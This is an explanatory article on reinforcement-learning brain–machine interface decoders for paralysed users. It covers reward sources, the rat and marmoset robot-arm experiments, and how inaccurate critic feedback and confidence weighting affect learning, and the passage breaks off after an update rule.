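# Reinforcement-learning brain–machine interfaces for paralysed users: reward design, the user's own evaluation and safe deployment

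## How a brain–machine interface can learn from reward

A brain–machine interface (BMI), or brain–computer interface (BCI), records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device such as a computer cursor, a robot arm or a wheelchair. It is intended mainly for people who have lost movement through spinal cord injury, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles). An algorithm called the decoder maps the recorded activity to commands. Engineers usually fit the decoder to examples in which they know, or assume, what movement the user intended. Some research groups use reinforcement learning instead. The decoder issues a command, receives a number that rates the result (the reward signal), and changes its mapping so that better-rated results become more likely. What the decoder learns depends on where the reward signal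 comes from, how often it is wrong and how soon it arrives.

### From brain to device

When a paralysed person attempts or imagines moving a cursor to the left, the activity of neurons changes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. Electrodes pick up this change. Arrays of fine needles inside the cortex record spikes, the electrical pulses of single neurons, each lasting less than five milliseconds. Sorrell, Rule and O’Leary (2021) explain in their review, *Brain–Machine Interfaces*, that the same arrays also record the combined firing of neighbouring cells and slower voltage waves from large populations. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, ECoG) each sum the activity of many thousands of neurons. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) write in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*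 that these signals tend to be steadier over time but give coarser cursor control. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) need no surgery but provide much less detail.

Software then reduces the raw voltages to features, a short list of numbers that vary with what the person is trying to do. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a man with ALS who has used an implanted BMI at home for more than 3,800 hours. For each of his 256 electrodes, the software counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold of 4.5 times that electrode's typical level and measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes show up. It does this in bins of 10 to 20 milliseconds, producing 512 numbers at least 50 times a second.

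The decoder turns these numbers into cursor movement. In a simple version, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, once for horizontal speed and once for vertical speed. The user sees where the cursor went, and this shapes the next attempt.

In a closed-loop test, the user sees and reacts to the device in real time. In an offline (or open-loop) test, researchers replay recorded brain activity through a decoder, so the user can't react to its mistakes. The decoder that does best in one kind of test may not do best in the other, because a user who sees the cursor veer off will correct it. Sorrell and colleagues reproduce a simulation by Willett and colleagues in which the average time to reach a target was 9.17 seconds after offline calibration, 6.39 seconds after recalibration on closed-loop data, and 4.89 seconds with the best settings found using the model.

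### Calibration without visible movement

Calibration means fitting the decoder to one user's brain activity, at the start or again later. Researchers usually do this with supervised learning. They pair the brain activity at each moment with the movement the user intended then, and choose the decoder's weights so that its output matches the intended movements as closely as possible. This is straightforward with an able-bodied monkey, because the animal moves its arm and a sensor records where the arm went.

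A paralysed person produces no such record. Researchers get around this by showing a target, asking the person to watch, imagine or attempt a movement towards it, and treating the instruction as the person's intention. Girdler, Caldbeck and Bae (2022), in *Neural Decoders Using Reinforcement Learning in Brain Machine Interfaces*, object that the correct answer then comes from the experimenter and not from the user. If the user's attention wanders, or they imagine the movement differently from one trial to the next, some labels will be wrong and nobody will notice. The procedure also works only while somebody is setting targets, so it cannot supply labels when the user is browsing the web or reaching for a cup.

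Supervised calibration works in paralysed people, and the best clinical systems rely on it. The man in the study by Card and colleagues regained cursor control in 0.8 minutes on an average day with the newest decoder and spent about nine minutes a day on cursor calibration in total. The argument for reinforcement learning is narrower than some of its advocates suggest. It could spare users the instructed trials and keep working when the target is unknown.

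The trials are a burden mainly because they must be repeated as the recorded signals change over time, which is called drift. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Stable Brain-Machine Interface Control*, Pohlmeyer, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2014) list the causes in implanted arrays: neurons disappear from the recordings or newly appear in them, electrodes fail, and neurons change how they fire. Even small movements of the electrodes against the brain can replace one recorded neuron with another. The brain itself also changes. Sorrell and colleagues review evidence that the activity behind a well-learned behaviour gradually reorganises even while the behaviour stays the same.

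Wilson and colleagues measured how changes in neural signals affected cursor control in 73 sessions that one participant completed over about five years. They separated two kinds of change. In the first, a channel's average activity shifts, which adds a constant pull to the cursor. Between sessions one to two weeks apart, the median pull was 0.79 times as strong as the user's own full push, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can remove this pull fairly easily by updating the averages. The second kind is harder to correct because the neurons come to signal different directions. The angle between the best decoder weights for two stretches of data was about 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees after one to two weeks, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap.

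More encouragingly, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, found that the broad pattern of activity during imagined reaching persisted in two people over 1,106 and 871 days, once they had mathematically aligned the recordings from different days. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a lasting pattern across the population of neurons does not help a decoder whose weights refer to particular electrodes unless something realigns the pattern with the decoder.

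Methods other than reinforcement learning can also do that job. Wilson and colleagues infer the likely target from the cursor's path and retrain the decoder on the inferred targets, which kept one participant in control for a month without any supervised retraining. Their method needs a decoder that still works well enough for the target to be inferred from its output, whereas a decoder that learns from reward can, in principle, start from random weights.

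### The learning loop

*Kernel Temporal Differences for Neural Decoding* (Bae, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues, 2015) describes the loop in standard reinforcement-learning terms, with time divided into steps numbered n.

1. The decoder receives the neural state x(n), the list of features at that step.
2. It selects an action a(n), for example "move left", and the device moves.
3. It receives a reward r(n+1) for the result.
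4. The user sees the new position, and the user's brain activity changes to x(n+1).

The rule that picks an action for each neural state is the policy, written π. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and that total is the return:

R(n) = r(n+1) + γ r(n+2) + γ² r(n+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives as r(n+3) adds 0.81 to the return. Two value functions then express what the decoder can expect if it follows the policy π:

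V(x) = E[R(n) | x(n) = x]

Q(x, a) = E[R(n) | x(n) = x, a(n) = a]

V is the average return from a neural state, and Q is the average return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. A decoder with accurate Q values only has to pick the action with the highest one. It does not know these values at the start, so it estimates them from experience. In Q-learning, the method that Girdler and colleagues found most often in their review, each step corrects the old estimate by a fraction η of its error:

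Q(x(n), a(n)) ← Q(x(n), a(n)) + η [r(n+1) + γ max Q(x(n+1), a) − Q(x(n), a(n))]

The maximum runs over all actions a available at the next step. In a made-up trial that ends after one action, there is no future term. If the decoder's estimate for "left" was 0.2, the reward is 1 and η is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. The decoder is then more likely to choose "left" when it receives similar brain activity. This update uses no label identifying "left" as the intended movement. But the decoder also has to try actions whose value is still uncertain, and in a BMI that means moving the device in ways the user did not ask for.

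### The user is part of the environment

In most applications of reinforcement learning the environment is a game board, a warehouse or a simulated world. Here it includes a person. DiGiovanna, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2009), in *Coadaptive Brain–Machine Interface via Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced the approach in experiments with rats, described one task from two sides:

| | User as learner | Decoder as learner |
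|---|---|---|
| State | Positions of the prosthetic arm and the goal | The user's brain activity |
| Action | A change in brain activity | A movement of the arm |
| Reward | Reaching the glass of water | A number that should match the user's goal |

In their rat experiment, only the animal could see the position of the robot arm. Any information about the arm and the target had to reach the decoder through the animal's brain activity. This works only if that activity reflects what the user wants given what the user sees.

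The user also learns. In 1969 Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to raise the firing rate of a single neuron in the motor cortex for a food reward. Later studies reviewed by Sorrell and colleagues found that people and animals adjust their brain activity to suit a decoder. They adjust quickly when the decoder uses patterns the brain already produces, but take several days of practice when it requires new ones.

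Bae and colleagues assume a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same while the decoder learns. A user who also learns breaks that assumption, and so does drift. In 2013 Merel, Fox and colleagues, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, treated user and decoder as two adapting agents and proposed an update rule that allows for the user's changes. The rule improved joint learning in simulation. Closed-loop tests are needed to show whether the two learners help or hinder each other in practice, but Girdler and colleagues found that most studies of reinforcement-learning decoders had used offline data, in which the user cannot respond to anything the decoder has learned.

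### Two meanings of "critic"

Many of these systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the device's action from brain activity. "Critic" is an ambiguous word here. In textbook reinforcement learning, as a chapter of *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning* on InformIT explains, the critic learns a value function and uses it to give the actor a more informative signal than the raw reward. A common form of that signal is the temporal-difference error:

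r(n+1) + γ V(x(n+1)) − V(x(n))

A positive error means the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and it makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. This kind of critic can turn a single reward at the end of a long task into guidance at every step. But r(n+1) is one of its inputs, so another source must supply the reward first.

The critic in most BMI papers is simpler and only classifies the last action as good or bad. In the system that Pohlmeyer and colleagues tested with marmosets, the critic output +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, and the actor adjusted its weights accordingly. Such a critic produces the reward itself and predicts nothing about the future. From here on, "critic" is used in this sense.

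How much an interface can learn from a good-or-bad label depends on the number of possible actions. The marmosets' robot could go to one of two targets, so a "wrong" label also identified the right one. The arm in the rat experiment had 27 possible movements at each step, so "wrong" would rule out one and leave 26. In tasks with many steps, a label that arrives at the end also does not show which of the earlier movements deserved it.

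The critic's label can also be wrong. Critic accuracy is the share of actions that the critic judges correctly. When the critic labels a correct action as wrong, this false penalty pushes the decoder away from a mapping that was working. Prins, Sanchez and Prasad (2014) stress in *A confidence metric for using neurobiological feedback* that decoders of this type are sensitive to the feedback they receive. The marmoset experiments mostly avoided this problem by using an ideal critic that was always right.

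### Where the reward comes from

An ideal critic is possible in a laboratory because the experimenter knows the target. Pohlmeyer and colleagues lit a lamp on one side, and the computer only had to check whether the robot had gone there. Such a reward reflects the experimenter's judgement, which agrees with the animal's wishes to the extent that the animal wants the food that follows a correct movement. At home, no experimenter sets the target, and a system that already knew which cup the user wanted would have little need to learn from reward.

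A designer can also write a formula that computes the reward from measurements. DiGiovanna and colleagues gave their decoder a reward of 1 when the robot arm came close to the target and −0.01 for each movement before that, which favours quick reaches. They could also add a partial reward that grew as the arm approached. These rewards depend on knowing where the goal is, but other terms, such as a penalty for collisions, need only sensors. The formula reflects the designer's view of good movement, which the user may not share. Someone carrying hot soup, for example, might prefer a slow arm. Rewards that an experimenter or designer defines are external rewards.

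Alternatively, the user can supply the reward. Pohlmeyer and colleagues suggest a puff of breath, a vocal cue or any small movement that the person can still make reliably. The system then does not need to know the target. But the user needs a dependable way to signal, which advancing paralysis may take away, and giving feedback takes effort. That effort may be bearable, because the group's decoder does not change without feedback, so a user could give it only when control has become worse. Something similar has already been done in home use. The man in the study by Card and colleagues rated the sentences that his speech decoder produced, and the researchers used those he confirmed as correct for further training. This is supervised learning, because a confirmed sentence gives the complete right answer, whereas a reward would only grade the output. But it shows that one user could judge a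 decoder's output over many months as part of ordinary use.

The most ambitious source of reward is brain activity that reflects the user's own evaluation, which is their judgement of whether the device did what they wanted, whether or not they express it. The best-known candidate is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in brain activity that follows an event the person perceives as a mistake. Mahmoudi and Sanchez (2011), in *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making*, turned instead to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, whose activity in rats predicted the probability of earning a reward. Such signals are wanted because, as *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics’ Control* (2025) points out, researchers label a patient's recordings with the movement they asked the patient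 to make, but nothing guarantees that the patient was satisfied with what the device then did.

A reward from the brain needs no target and no deliberate effort, but it does need a second decoder to recognise approval or disapproval. That decoder must also learn from labelled examples, so whoever defines the labels influences the result. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a decoder that estimates from brain signals the probability that a robot's action was near-optimal. The decoder learns from labels that measure how far the action was from the optimal one, so the task sets the standard for a good action even though the signal comes from a person's brain. Similarly, nucleus accumbens activity that reflects an expectation of food is not quite the same as the user's judgement that the interface did what they meant.

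Researchers can also combine reward sources. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) starts with a designer's reward for success and for avoiding collisions. An ErrP decoder estimates the probability that the person perceived an error, and the system converts this estimate into a second reward, which is positive when the probability is below one half and negative when it is above. The system multiplies this second reward by a weight α and adds it to the first. By choosing α, the designer decides how much the person's disapproval counts when their brain signals it for a movement that the designer's formula favours.

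## Rats and marmosets that controlled a robot arm through good-or-bad feedback

DiGiovanna and colleagues introduced the approach in experiments with three thirsty rats, which steered a robot arm towards one of two levers outside their cage. When the arm came close enough, the rat received a drop of water and the decoder received its reward. Five years later, Pohlmeyer and colleagues gave two marmosets a simpler task, a single choice between left and right, which the decoder learned in about five trials.

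### Rats: many small movements towards a lever

The rats first learned the task with their paws. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into the water dispenser. Lights marked the left or right side, levers slid out in the cage and next to the robot, and the robot automatically moved to the correct lever. To get water, the rat had to hold down the matching lever in the cage for half a second while the robot did the same with its own. The researchers then switched off the lights nearest the rat, one set after another, until it had to watch the robot to know which lever to press. They kept only rats that got at least 80% of trials right within 25 days.

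Next, they implanted 16 electrodes in the forelimb area of the motor cortex on each side of the brain and recorded 16 to 29 neurons per rat. From then on, the decoder moved the robot, choosing one of 27 actions (26 directions or staying put) every tenth of a second. Each trial lasted at most 4.3 seconds. The levers in the cage still came out, but the rats mostly sat still in front of the dispenser and watched the arm. Their neurons nevertheless fired differently for the two targets.

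The decoder was a small neural network that took in the last 600 milliseconds of firing and estimated the value Q of each action. Because a reach takes many steps and the main reward comes at the end, the decoder used a variant of Q-learning called Q(λ). Q(λ) keeps a fading record of recent actions and corrects the estimated value of all of them when a reward arrives. An action taken k steps earlier gets a share (γλ)ᵏ of the correction, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. If γλ were 0.8, an action three steps back would get about half the correction.

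To define the reward, the researchers gave every arm position a closeness score d. It peaked at the target and fell with distance, most slowly along the straight line from the starting point. A trial succeeded once d reached a threshold D. The optional partial reward for getting nearer followed the formula

r = −0.01 + exp[−s(D − d)]

The exponential term equals 1 at the threshold and shrinks as the arm gets further away, more quickly when s is large. The −0.01 is a penalty for each movement. This partial reward helped with one rat, but DiGiovanna and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of s. The rats themselves got water only for a completed reach.

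The threshold also set the difficulty. At first it lay near the robot's starting position, so a few roughly correct movements were enough to succeed and the rat stayed interested. Once a rat succeeded in more than 60% of trials for both targets, the next session required the arm to get closer to the lever. At the hardest level, every rat had at least one session that fell 20–35% below the 60% criterion while the rat and decoder adjusted.

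The three rats succeeded in 68%, 74% and 73% of trials, averaged over all levels and both targets. A simulated robot that moved at random succeeded in 14.5%. The rats' reaches were also faster, averaging 1.1 to 1.3 seconds compared with 2.7 seconds for the random robot.

The randomly moving robot is a weak baseline, however. DiGiovanna and colleagues also trained a decoder on scrambled recordings, which held no usable information about the target. It learned to move the arm to the right every time and succeeded in 47% of trials. The gap between 47% and roughly 70% is therefore a fairer estimate of what the rats' brain activity contributed.

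The decoders also ended up using very few of the 27 actions. For one typical rat, the number fell from five to three over the sessions. In this rat's successful trials to the right, the decoder made the same direct movement 90% of the time. In its successful trials to the left, half of the movements still headed for the right-hand target and about 40% brought the arm back, so these reaches took almost three times as long. The rat seems to have moved the arm right by habit and changed course when it saw the arm heading the wrong way. If so, visual feedback was essential, and an offline replay could not have revealed the strategy.

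The decoder needed more help from the researchers than the basic loop suggests. A decoder with random weights moved the arm jerkily and tended to favour one target. After the first session, the researchers retrained several networks offline on about 70% of that session's trials, with 400 to 1,000 passes through the data, and kept the one that did best on the remaining trials. From then on, the decoder learned only while the rat was using it, over six to ten days in total. The researchers still adjusted its settings by hand. They also limited how much it could learn from failed trials, because a run of failures could push all its value estimates towards zero.

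### Marmosets: one choice per trial

Pohlmeyer and colleagues removed most of these complications. Their decoder made one choice per trial and received feedback immediately, so it did not have to identify which of many movements had led to the reward.

An array of 16 fine wires in the arm and hand area of each marmoset's motor cortex picked up about 20 signals, each from a single neuron or a small group of neurons. The monkey started a trial by resting a hand on a touch pad. About a second later a tone sounded, the robot arm came out from behind a screen, and a lamp lit up on the left or right. If the robot went to the lit side, the monkey got a waxworm or a piece of marshmallow.

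The monkeys had already practised controlling the robot by hand. Reaching to a second sensor sent the robot left, and keeping the hand still on the pad sent it right. This gave the decoder two clearly different patterns to tell apart, because motor cortex activity differs between reaching and resting.

For each trial, the software counted the spikes on every channel during the two seconds after the tone and scaled the counts to lie between −1 and 1. These numbers went into a network with five hidden nodes and two output nodes, one for each robot movement. The network's weights started as random numbers between −0.075 and 0.075. The software chose the movement with the higher output, and the ideal critic then sent the network +1 or −1.

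### The Hebbian update

Hebb's rule is a simple model of learning in the brain, in which the strength of a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The marmosets' decoder used a version that also depends on reward. Prins and colleagues set it out for a node j that receives inputs xᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ:

Pⱼ = tanh(Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

xⱼ = +1 if Pⱼ is positive, −1 if it is negative

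The function tanh squeezes the weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1. Pⱼ therefore expresses how strongly the node leans one way, and xⱼ is the all-or-nothing version of the same answer. After feedback r, which is +1 or −1, each weight changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = μ r (xⱼ − Pⱼ) xᵢ + μ (1 − r)(1 − xⱼ − Pⱼ) xᵢ

Here μ is the learning rate. Prins and colleagues allow separate rates for the two terms, while Pohlmeyer and colleagues used a single rate for each layer, 0.01 for the hidden nodes and 0.05 for the output nodes.

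After a correct action, r is 1 and the second term vanishes. What remains pushes the node further in the direction it was already leaning. After a wrong action both terms count, and they push the other way. With an input of 1, the weight changes by these multiples of μ:

| Node's leaning Pⱼ | Output xⱼ | Change after +1 | Change after −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.99 | +1 | +0.01 | −1.99 |
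| −0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | +5.6 |

As a node's output grows stronger, positive feedback changes its weights less, so a decoder that is consistently right almost stops learning. Negative feedback still changes the weights a lot. If one output node is positive and the other negative, a −1 lowers the first and raises the second, which makes the other movement more likely when similar brain activity recurs. In one session that Pohlmeyer and colleagues show in detail, a single wrong movement on trial 23 quickly shifted the weights to a different mapping, which also worked. This sensitivity makes mistaken negative feedback dangerous.

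This rule uses only the outcome of the latest choice, whereas the Q-learning in the rat experiment also estimated future rewards.

### Replaying every stored trial

A decoder with random weights makes random movements, and a monkey that gets no food soon loses patience. Pohlmeyer and colleagues therefore made the decoder learn more from each trial by storing all the trials of the session and running the whole collection through the update rule ten times after every robot movement.

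The decoder makes ten updates after the first trial and 20 after the second, and by the end of the fifth it has made 150. "Learned in five trials" therefore describes the monkey's time, which is what matters to a user, but the algorithm had practised far more than that. Replay has little downside when the stored feedback is correct, but a wrong label would also stay in the collection, and the decoder would train on it again after every later trial.

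### How well the marmosets' decoder worked

After the first five trials of each session, the robot went to the correct side in 93% of trials with one monkey and 89% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. The decoder's starting weights made little difference. When the researchers replayed the first 30 trials of 17 recorded sessions, 100 times each with new random weights, the decoder averaged 94% and 90% correct.

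They also checked that the decoder was using brain activity by shuffling the neural recordings among the trials while keeping the order of the targets. Accuracy fell to chance. If the decoder had only learned a pattern in the sequence of targets, its accuracy would have stayed above chance.

Comparing the rats' lower scores with the marmosets' means little because the tasks were so different. A marmoset's decoder had to get one choice right, while a rat's had to produce a series of movements that ended in the right place. The ease of the marmosets' task probably mattered more than the learning rule. In Girdler and colleagues' table, Bae and colleagues' quite different decoder also reached 90% on its first day with a marmoset choosing between two targets. Girdler and colleagues suggest that the rats may have scored lower because they are harder to keep engaged and because reaching involves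 their whole body.

More impressively, the decoder adapted to changes in the recorded signals. When the researchers cut off a random half of the signals after the tenth trial, it regained accurate control within about five trials, both in live tests with one of the monkeys and in simulations with recordings from both. In other tests, they hid half of the signals until after the tenth trial. New signals can also disturb a decoder because it has never learned what weight to give them, but accuracy dipped only slightly, again for about five trials.

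For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary linear decoder to the first five trials of each simulation and then left it unchanged. It did well until the signals changed. Its performance fell close to chance when half the signals were lost and also dropped when new ones appeared, and it did not recover in either case.

In the longest test, which lasted up to 17 days, the decoder normally started each session with the weights it had learned in the one before. Over the first 25 trials of sessions with a steady set of signals, its accuracy averaged 86% with the first monkey and 93% with the second. Halfway through the test, a broken connector removed half of the second monkey's signals, and accuracy dropped by only 4%. The researchers simulated the same loss in two of the first monkey's sessions, which went at least as well as two later sessions with all signals present. One of those later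 sessions, on day 14, began with weights saved from day 6 instead of from the previous session.

These tests are good evidence for letting a decoder adapt, but weaker evidence that it should adapt by reinforcement learning, because the decoder used for comparison could not adapt at all. In most experiments of the time, researchers recalibrated their decoders at least once a day. A supervised decoder that also updated after every trial would have been a harder test, and it was feasible because the computer already had the correct side for each trial.

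### How much carries over to paralysed users

The marmosets' interface offered only two movements, so it was closer to a switch than to an arm. By a rough calculation, a left-or-right choice that is correct 90% of the time conveys about half a bit of information. The decoder needed two seconds of brain activity for each choice, so its maximum rate was about a quarter of a bit per second. Girdler and colleagues cite a cursor-typing study in which people with ALS or spinal cord injury averaged 2.4 bits per second with a conventional decoder.

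The Hebbian rule can handle more actions, but learning takes longer. In a simulation with artificial neurons that Girdler and colleagues review, it learned two targets after two trials, then took up to 50 more to learn four. The rats' decoder also gives reason for caution about adding actions, since it settled on about three of the 27 available. Even in 2025, *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics’ Control* dealt with a two-class problem, and the system's developers had not been able to run real-time experiments with patients.

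All five animals could also move. The marmosets' decoder learned without movement data, as required, but the brain activity it separated came from animals that had learned to reach for one target and keep still for the other. A paralysed person would have to produce two equally distinct patterns by attempting or imagining movements, without feeling an arm move. Subjects also adjust their firing patterns when they control a device without moving, which gives the decoder more to explore, according to *Clustering Based Kernel Reinforcement Learning for Neural Adaptation in Brain-Machine Interfaces*. The rats are somewhat closer to the intended user because they mostly sat still while the robot moved. They too had learned the task through movement, although a person would not need weeks of lever training to understand which target to aim for.

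The marmosets usually lost interest after 30 to 50 trials, once they had eaten enough, and some fell asleep. Seventeen days is long enough for recordings to drift considerably, as Wilson and colleagues' measurements in a person showed, but the decoder was in use for only a small part of that time. The experiment did not show what happens to such a decoder over a full day of use, when a tired user's brain activity changes and the decoder keeps adjusting to it.

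The most important difference from home use is that the marmosets' decoder learned from an ideal critic, whose feedback was always right. With only two targets, this feedback always identified the correct one, so the decoder had as much information as it would have got from the labelled examples that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. When Pohlmeyer and colleagues deliberately made some of the feedback wrong, the decoder's accuracy fell as the critic's did. Later in 2014, Roset, Gant and colleagues used the same kind of update live with a man with a spinal cord injury (*An adaptive brain actuated system for augmenting rehabilitation*). Their critic took its feedback from his brain's response to mistakes, but often misread that response.

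## What happens when the feedback is wrong

Pohlmeyer and colleagues tested wrong feedback in five live sessions with one of their marmosets and in 1,700 simulations that used recordings from both animals. The task was still a choice between left and right, but the share of the critic's good-or-bad labels that were correct now ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. The decoder's accuracy over the first 30 trials fell along with the critic's. Prins and colleagues, from the same research group, later described the critic's accuracy as a ceiling on the decoder's.

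A limit on accuracy would be a serious problem for any decoder that takes its reward from the brain. In earlier animal work, Prins and colleagues had read reward signals from brain activity with less than 90% accuracy. They therefore used simulations to test how an imperfect critic (the source of the feedback) harms the decoder, and whether the decoder could avoid this harm by ignoring some of the feedback.

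Prins and colleagues used both synthetic and real data. The synthetic data came from the Izhikevich model, a pair of equations that imitates how a neuron's voltage builds up and discharges as a spike. One group of artificial neurons fired for the first action, another fired for the second, and a third added noise. The real data came from 97 trials that a marmoset completed over two days, excluding those in which it made the wrong movement or ignored the task. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, starting from random weights each time. One version of the decoder learned from all the feedback, while the other was meant to ignore any feedback that was wrong.

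| Data | Critic accuracy | Correct actions, all feedback used | Correct actions, wrong feedback ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Synthetic | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Marmoset | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Marmoset | 90% | 77% | 83% |

With a perfect critic, both versions averaged 94% on the synthetic data. These averages count every trial, including the mistakes the decoder made before it was trained. The 90% accurate critic therefore accounts for only about 7 of the 13 percentage points between the 87% average and a perfect score.

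The marmoset results were lower partly because the real recordings separated the two choices less clearly than the synthetic data did. When Prins and colleagues weakened the input to 40% of the artificial neurons, the synthetic results resembled the marmoset's. With even noisier data, the decoder performed only slightly better than chance even when the critic was accurate, because better feedback cannot supply information that is missing from the motor signals.

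### Why false penalties do so much damage

Suppose the decoder chooses correctly 90% of the time, and the critic is 90% accurate for right and wrong actions alike. On average, 100 actions then receive these labels:

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct actions | 81 | 9 |
| 10 wrong actions | 1 | 9 |

Half of the 18 penalties are false, but only one of the 82 rewards is undeserved. If the decoder is right with probability p and the critic with probability c, the false share of all penalties is

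p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c]

When the decoder's accuracy p equals the critic's accuracy c, half of the penalties are false, meaning that they follow correct actions. If the decoder becomes more accurate than the critic, most of the penalties are false. With a 90% accurate critic, only 14% are false early in learning, when the decoder might be right 60% of the time, but 68% are false if the decoder reaches 95%.

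The formula assumes that the critic is equally good at recognising right and wrong actions. If it is not, its overall accuracy can be misleading. For example, when a decoder is right 90% of the time, a critic that approves every action is also 90% accurate but never detects a mistake. To judge a critic, researchers need to know how often it penalises correct actions and how often it catches wrong ones.

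False penalties would matter less if rewards and penalties had equal effects on the decoder. Under the Hebbian rule from the marmoset experiments, they don't. For a node with output +1 and the same learning rate for reward and penalty, the rule simplifies to

Δw = μ(r − P)x

Take a node that already leans strongly towards the right choice, with P = 0.9, an input x of 0.5 and a learning rate μ of 0.05. Its weight changes as follows:

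- After a reward: 0.05 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = +0.0025
- After a false penalty: 0.05 × (−1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = −0.0475

Undoing one false penalty would take 19 rewards of this size, but a 90% accurate critic gives only nine for every false penalty. The node's P therefore falls until the gains and losses balance at P = 2c − 1, where c is the critic's accuracy, or 0.8 for this critic. The same false penalty changes the node for the other movement even more. If that node's output is −1 and its P is −0.9, the full rule raises its weight by 0.1475, about three times as much as the first node's weight falls.

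A node with a lean of 0.8 still favours the right choice, but the decoder performs poorly when several false penalties come close together, or when one comes before it has settled on a mapping. In one simulated session with a 60% accurate critic, the decoder's first choice was right, the critic labelled it as wrong, and the decoder got the next trial wrong. It was right in 47% of that session's trials. With the same neural data, order of trials and critic labels, the version designed to ignore wrong feedback was right in 80%.

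Prins and colleagues' decoder learned only from the latest trial, so each false label affected it only once. False labels would do more damage with the marmosets' replay method, which reuses earlier trials. They would also be harder to recover from with more actions. A decoder that wrongly abandons the correct action has only one alternative to try when there are two choices, but with the 27 actions of the rats' decoder, it could make many wrong movements before returning to the correct one.

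### Learning from a critic that is often wrong

The ceiling does not apply to every learning decoder. If the critic's errors are random, a correct action receives average feedback of 2c − 1, where c is the critic's accuracy, and a wrong action receives the negative of that. For a 70% accurate critic, the averages are +0.4 and −0.4, which are easy to tell apart after enough trials. With this critic, a decoder that took the majority of nine judgements of the same choice, made in response to the same pattern of brain activity, would reach the right verdict about 90% of the time.

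A lower learning rate has a similar effect, because each label changes the weights less and the decoder averages over more labels. But this makes the decoder slower to adapt. The marmosets' decoder recovered from lost signals within a few trials because it responded strongly to each piece of feedback. A decoder that needs nine judgements before it updates cannot recover that quickly, and the user has to put up with its mistakes in the meantime.

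Averaging also fails if the critic repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. Prins and colleagues made their critic's errors random, but a real critic might misjudge some movements more often than others. Suppose the decoder makes no mistakes, left and right are equally common, and the critic is 90% accurate overall but makes all its errors on movements to the left. One in five correct leftward movements then receives a penalty, and collecting more feedback repeats the bias.

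There is little evidence from real critics. Girdler and colleagues report that in the experiment by Roset and colleagues, the decoder and its brain-based critic each reached about 65% accuracy over four closed-loop sessions. This fits the idea that the critic's accuracy sets a ceiling on the decoder's. But the experiment had only one participant, and both the decoder and the critic relied on scalp recordings, so poor signals could have limited both.

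Girdler and colleagues also describe decoders that limit the effect of surprising feedback. These use correntropy, a measure of similarity that gives very large errors little influence, so the decoder's weights change less when feedback is far from the decoder's prediction. In recordings from one monkey doing a four-target task with obstacles, this raised the success rate from 44.63% to 68.79%. The comparison does not show how much wrong feedback the method can tolerate, because correntropy also helps with noisy brain signals. The method also needs careful tuning. When an electrode fails and a good decoder suddenly starts making mistakes, the penalties are surprising but correct, and a decoder that gives them little weight will take longer to recover.

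### Using feedback only when the critic is confident

Prins and colleagues proposed that the critic send the decoder two numbers, the label r and its confidence ρ in that label. The decoder would update its weights only when confidence was high. Pohlmeyer and colleagues had given similar advice, even if following it meant that the decoder received feedback less often.

In the simulations, however, ρ was 1 whenever the label was correct and 0 whenever it was wrong. No real critic has this information. A critic that did could correct every error by reversing the label, because there are only two possible labels. The last column of the results table therefore describes a decoder whose critic is never wrong but sometimes provides no useful feedback. It does not show how well a realistic confidence measure would work.

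For a real critic, Prins and colleagues suggest estimating confidence from how far the brain activity lies from the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier learns this boundary from examples of "good" and "bad" responses. Confidence is low for a response near the boundary, which could belong to either group, and high for one far from it, which looks typical of its group.

A measure like this can help without being perfect. In a made-up example, a critic is 80% accurate overall, 95% accurate for the half of its judgements in which it is most confident, and 65% accurate for the rest. If the decoder is right 90% of the time and uses all the feedback, 69% of the penalties are false. Using only the confident half lowers this to 32%, but those false penalties still push the decoder the wrong way, and it has half as much feedback to learn from.

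Prins and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes by the critic remain an unsolved problem. Distance from the boundary helps when "good" and "bad" responses overlap, because most errors then fall near the line. It doesn't help if some of the critic's training examples were mislabelled. A user might also react strongly to something other than the device's last movement, such as a sudden noise. If that reaction resembled the response to a mistake, the critic could penalise a correct action with high confidence.

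### A penalty left in the equation

Prins and colleagues print the new update rule as follows, written here with a single learning rate:

Δwᵢⱼ = μ ρr (xⱼ − Pⱼ) xᵢ + μ (1 − ρr)(1 − xⱼ − Pⱼ) xᵢ

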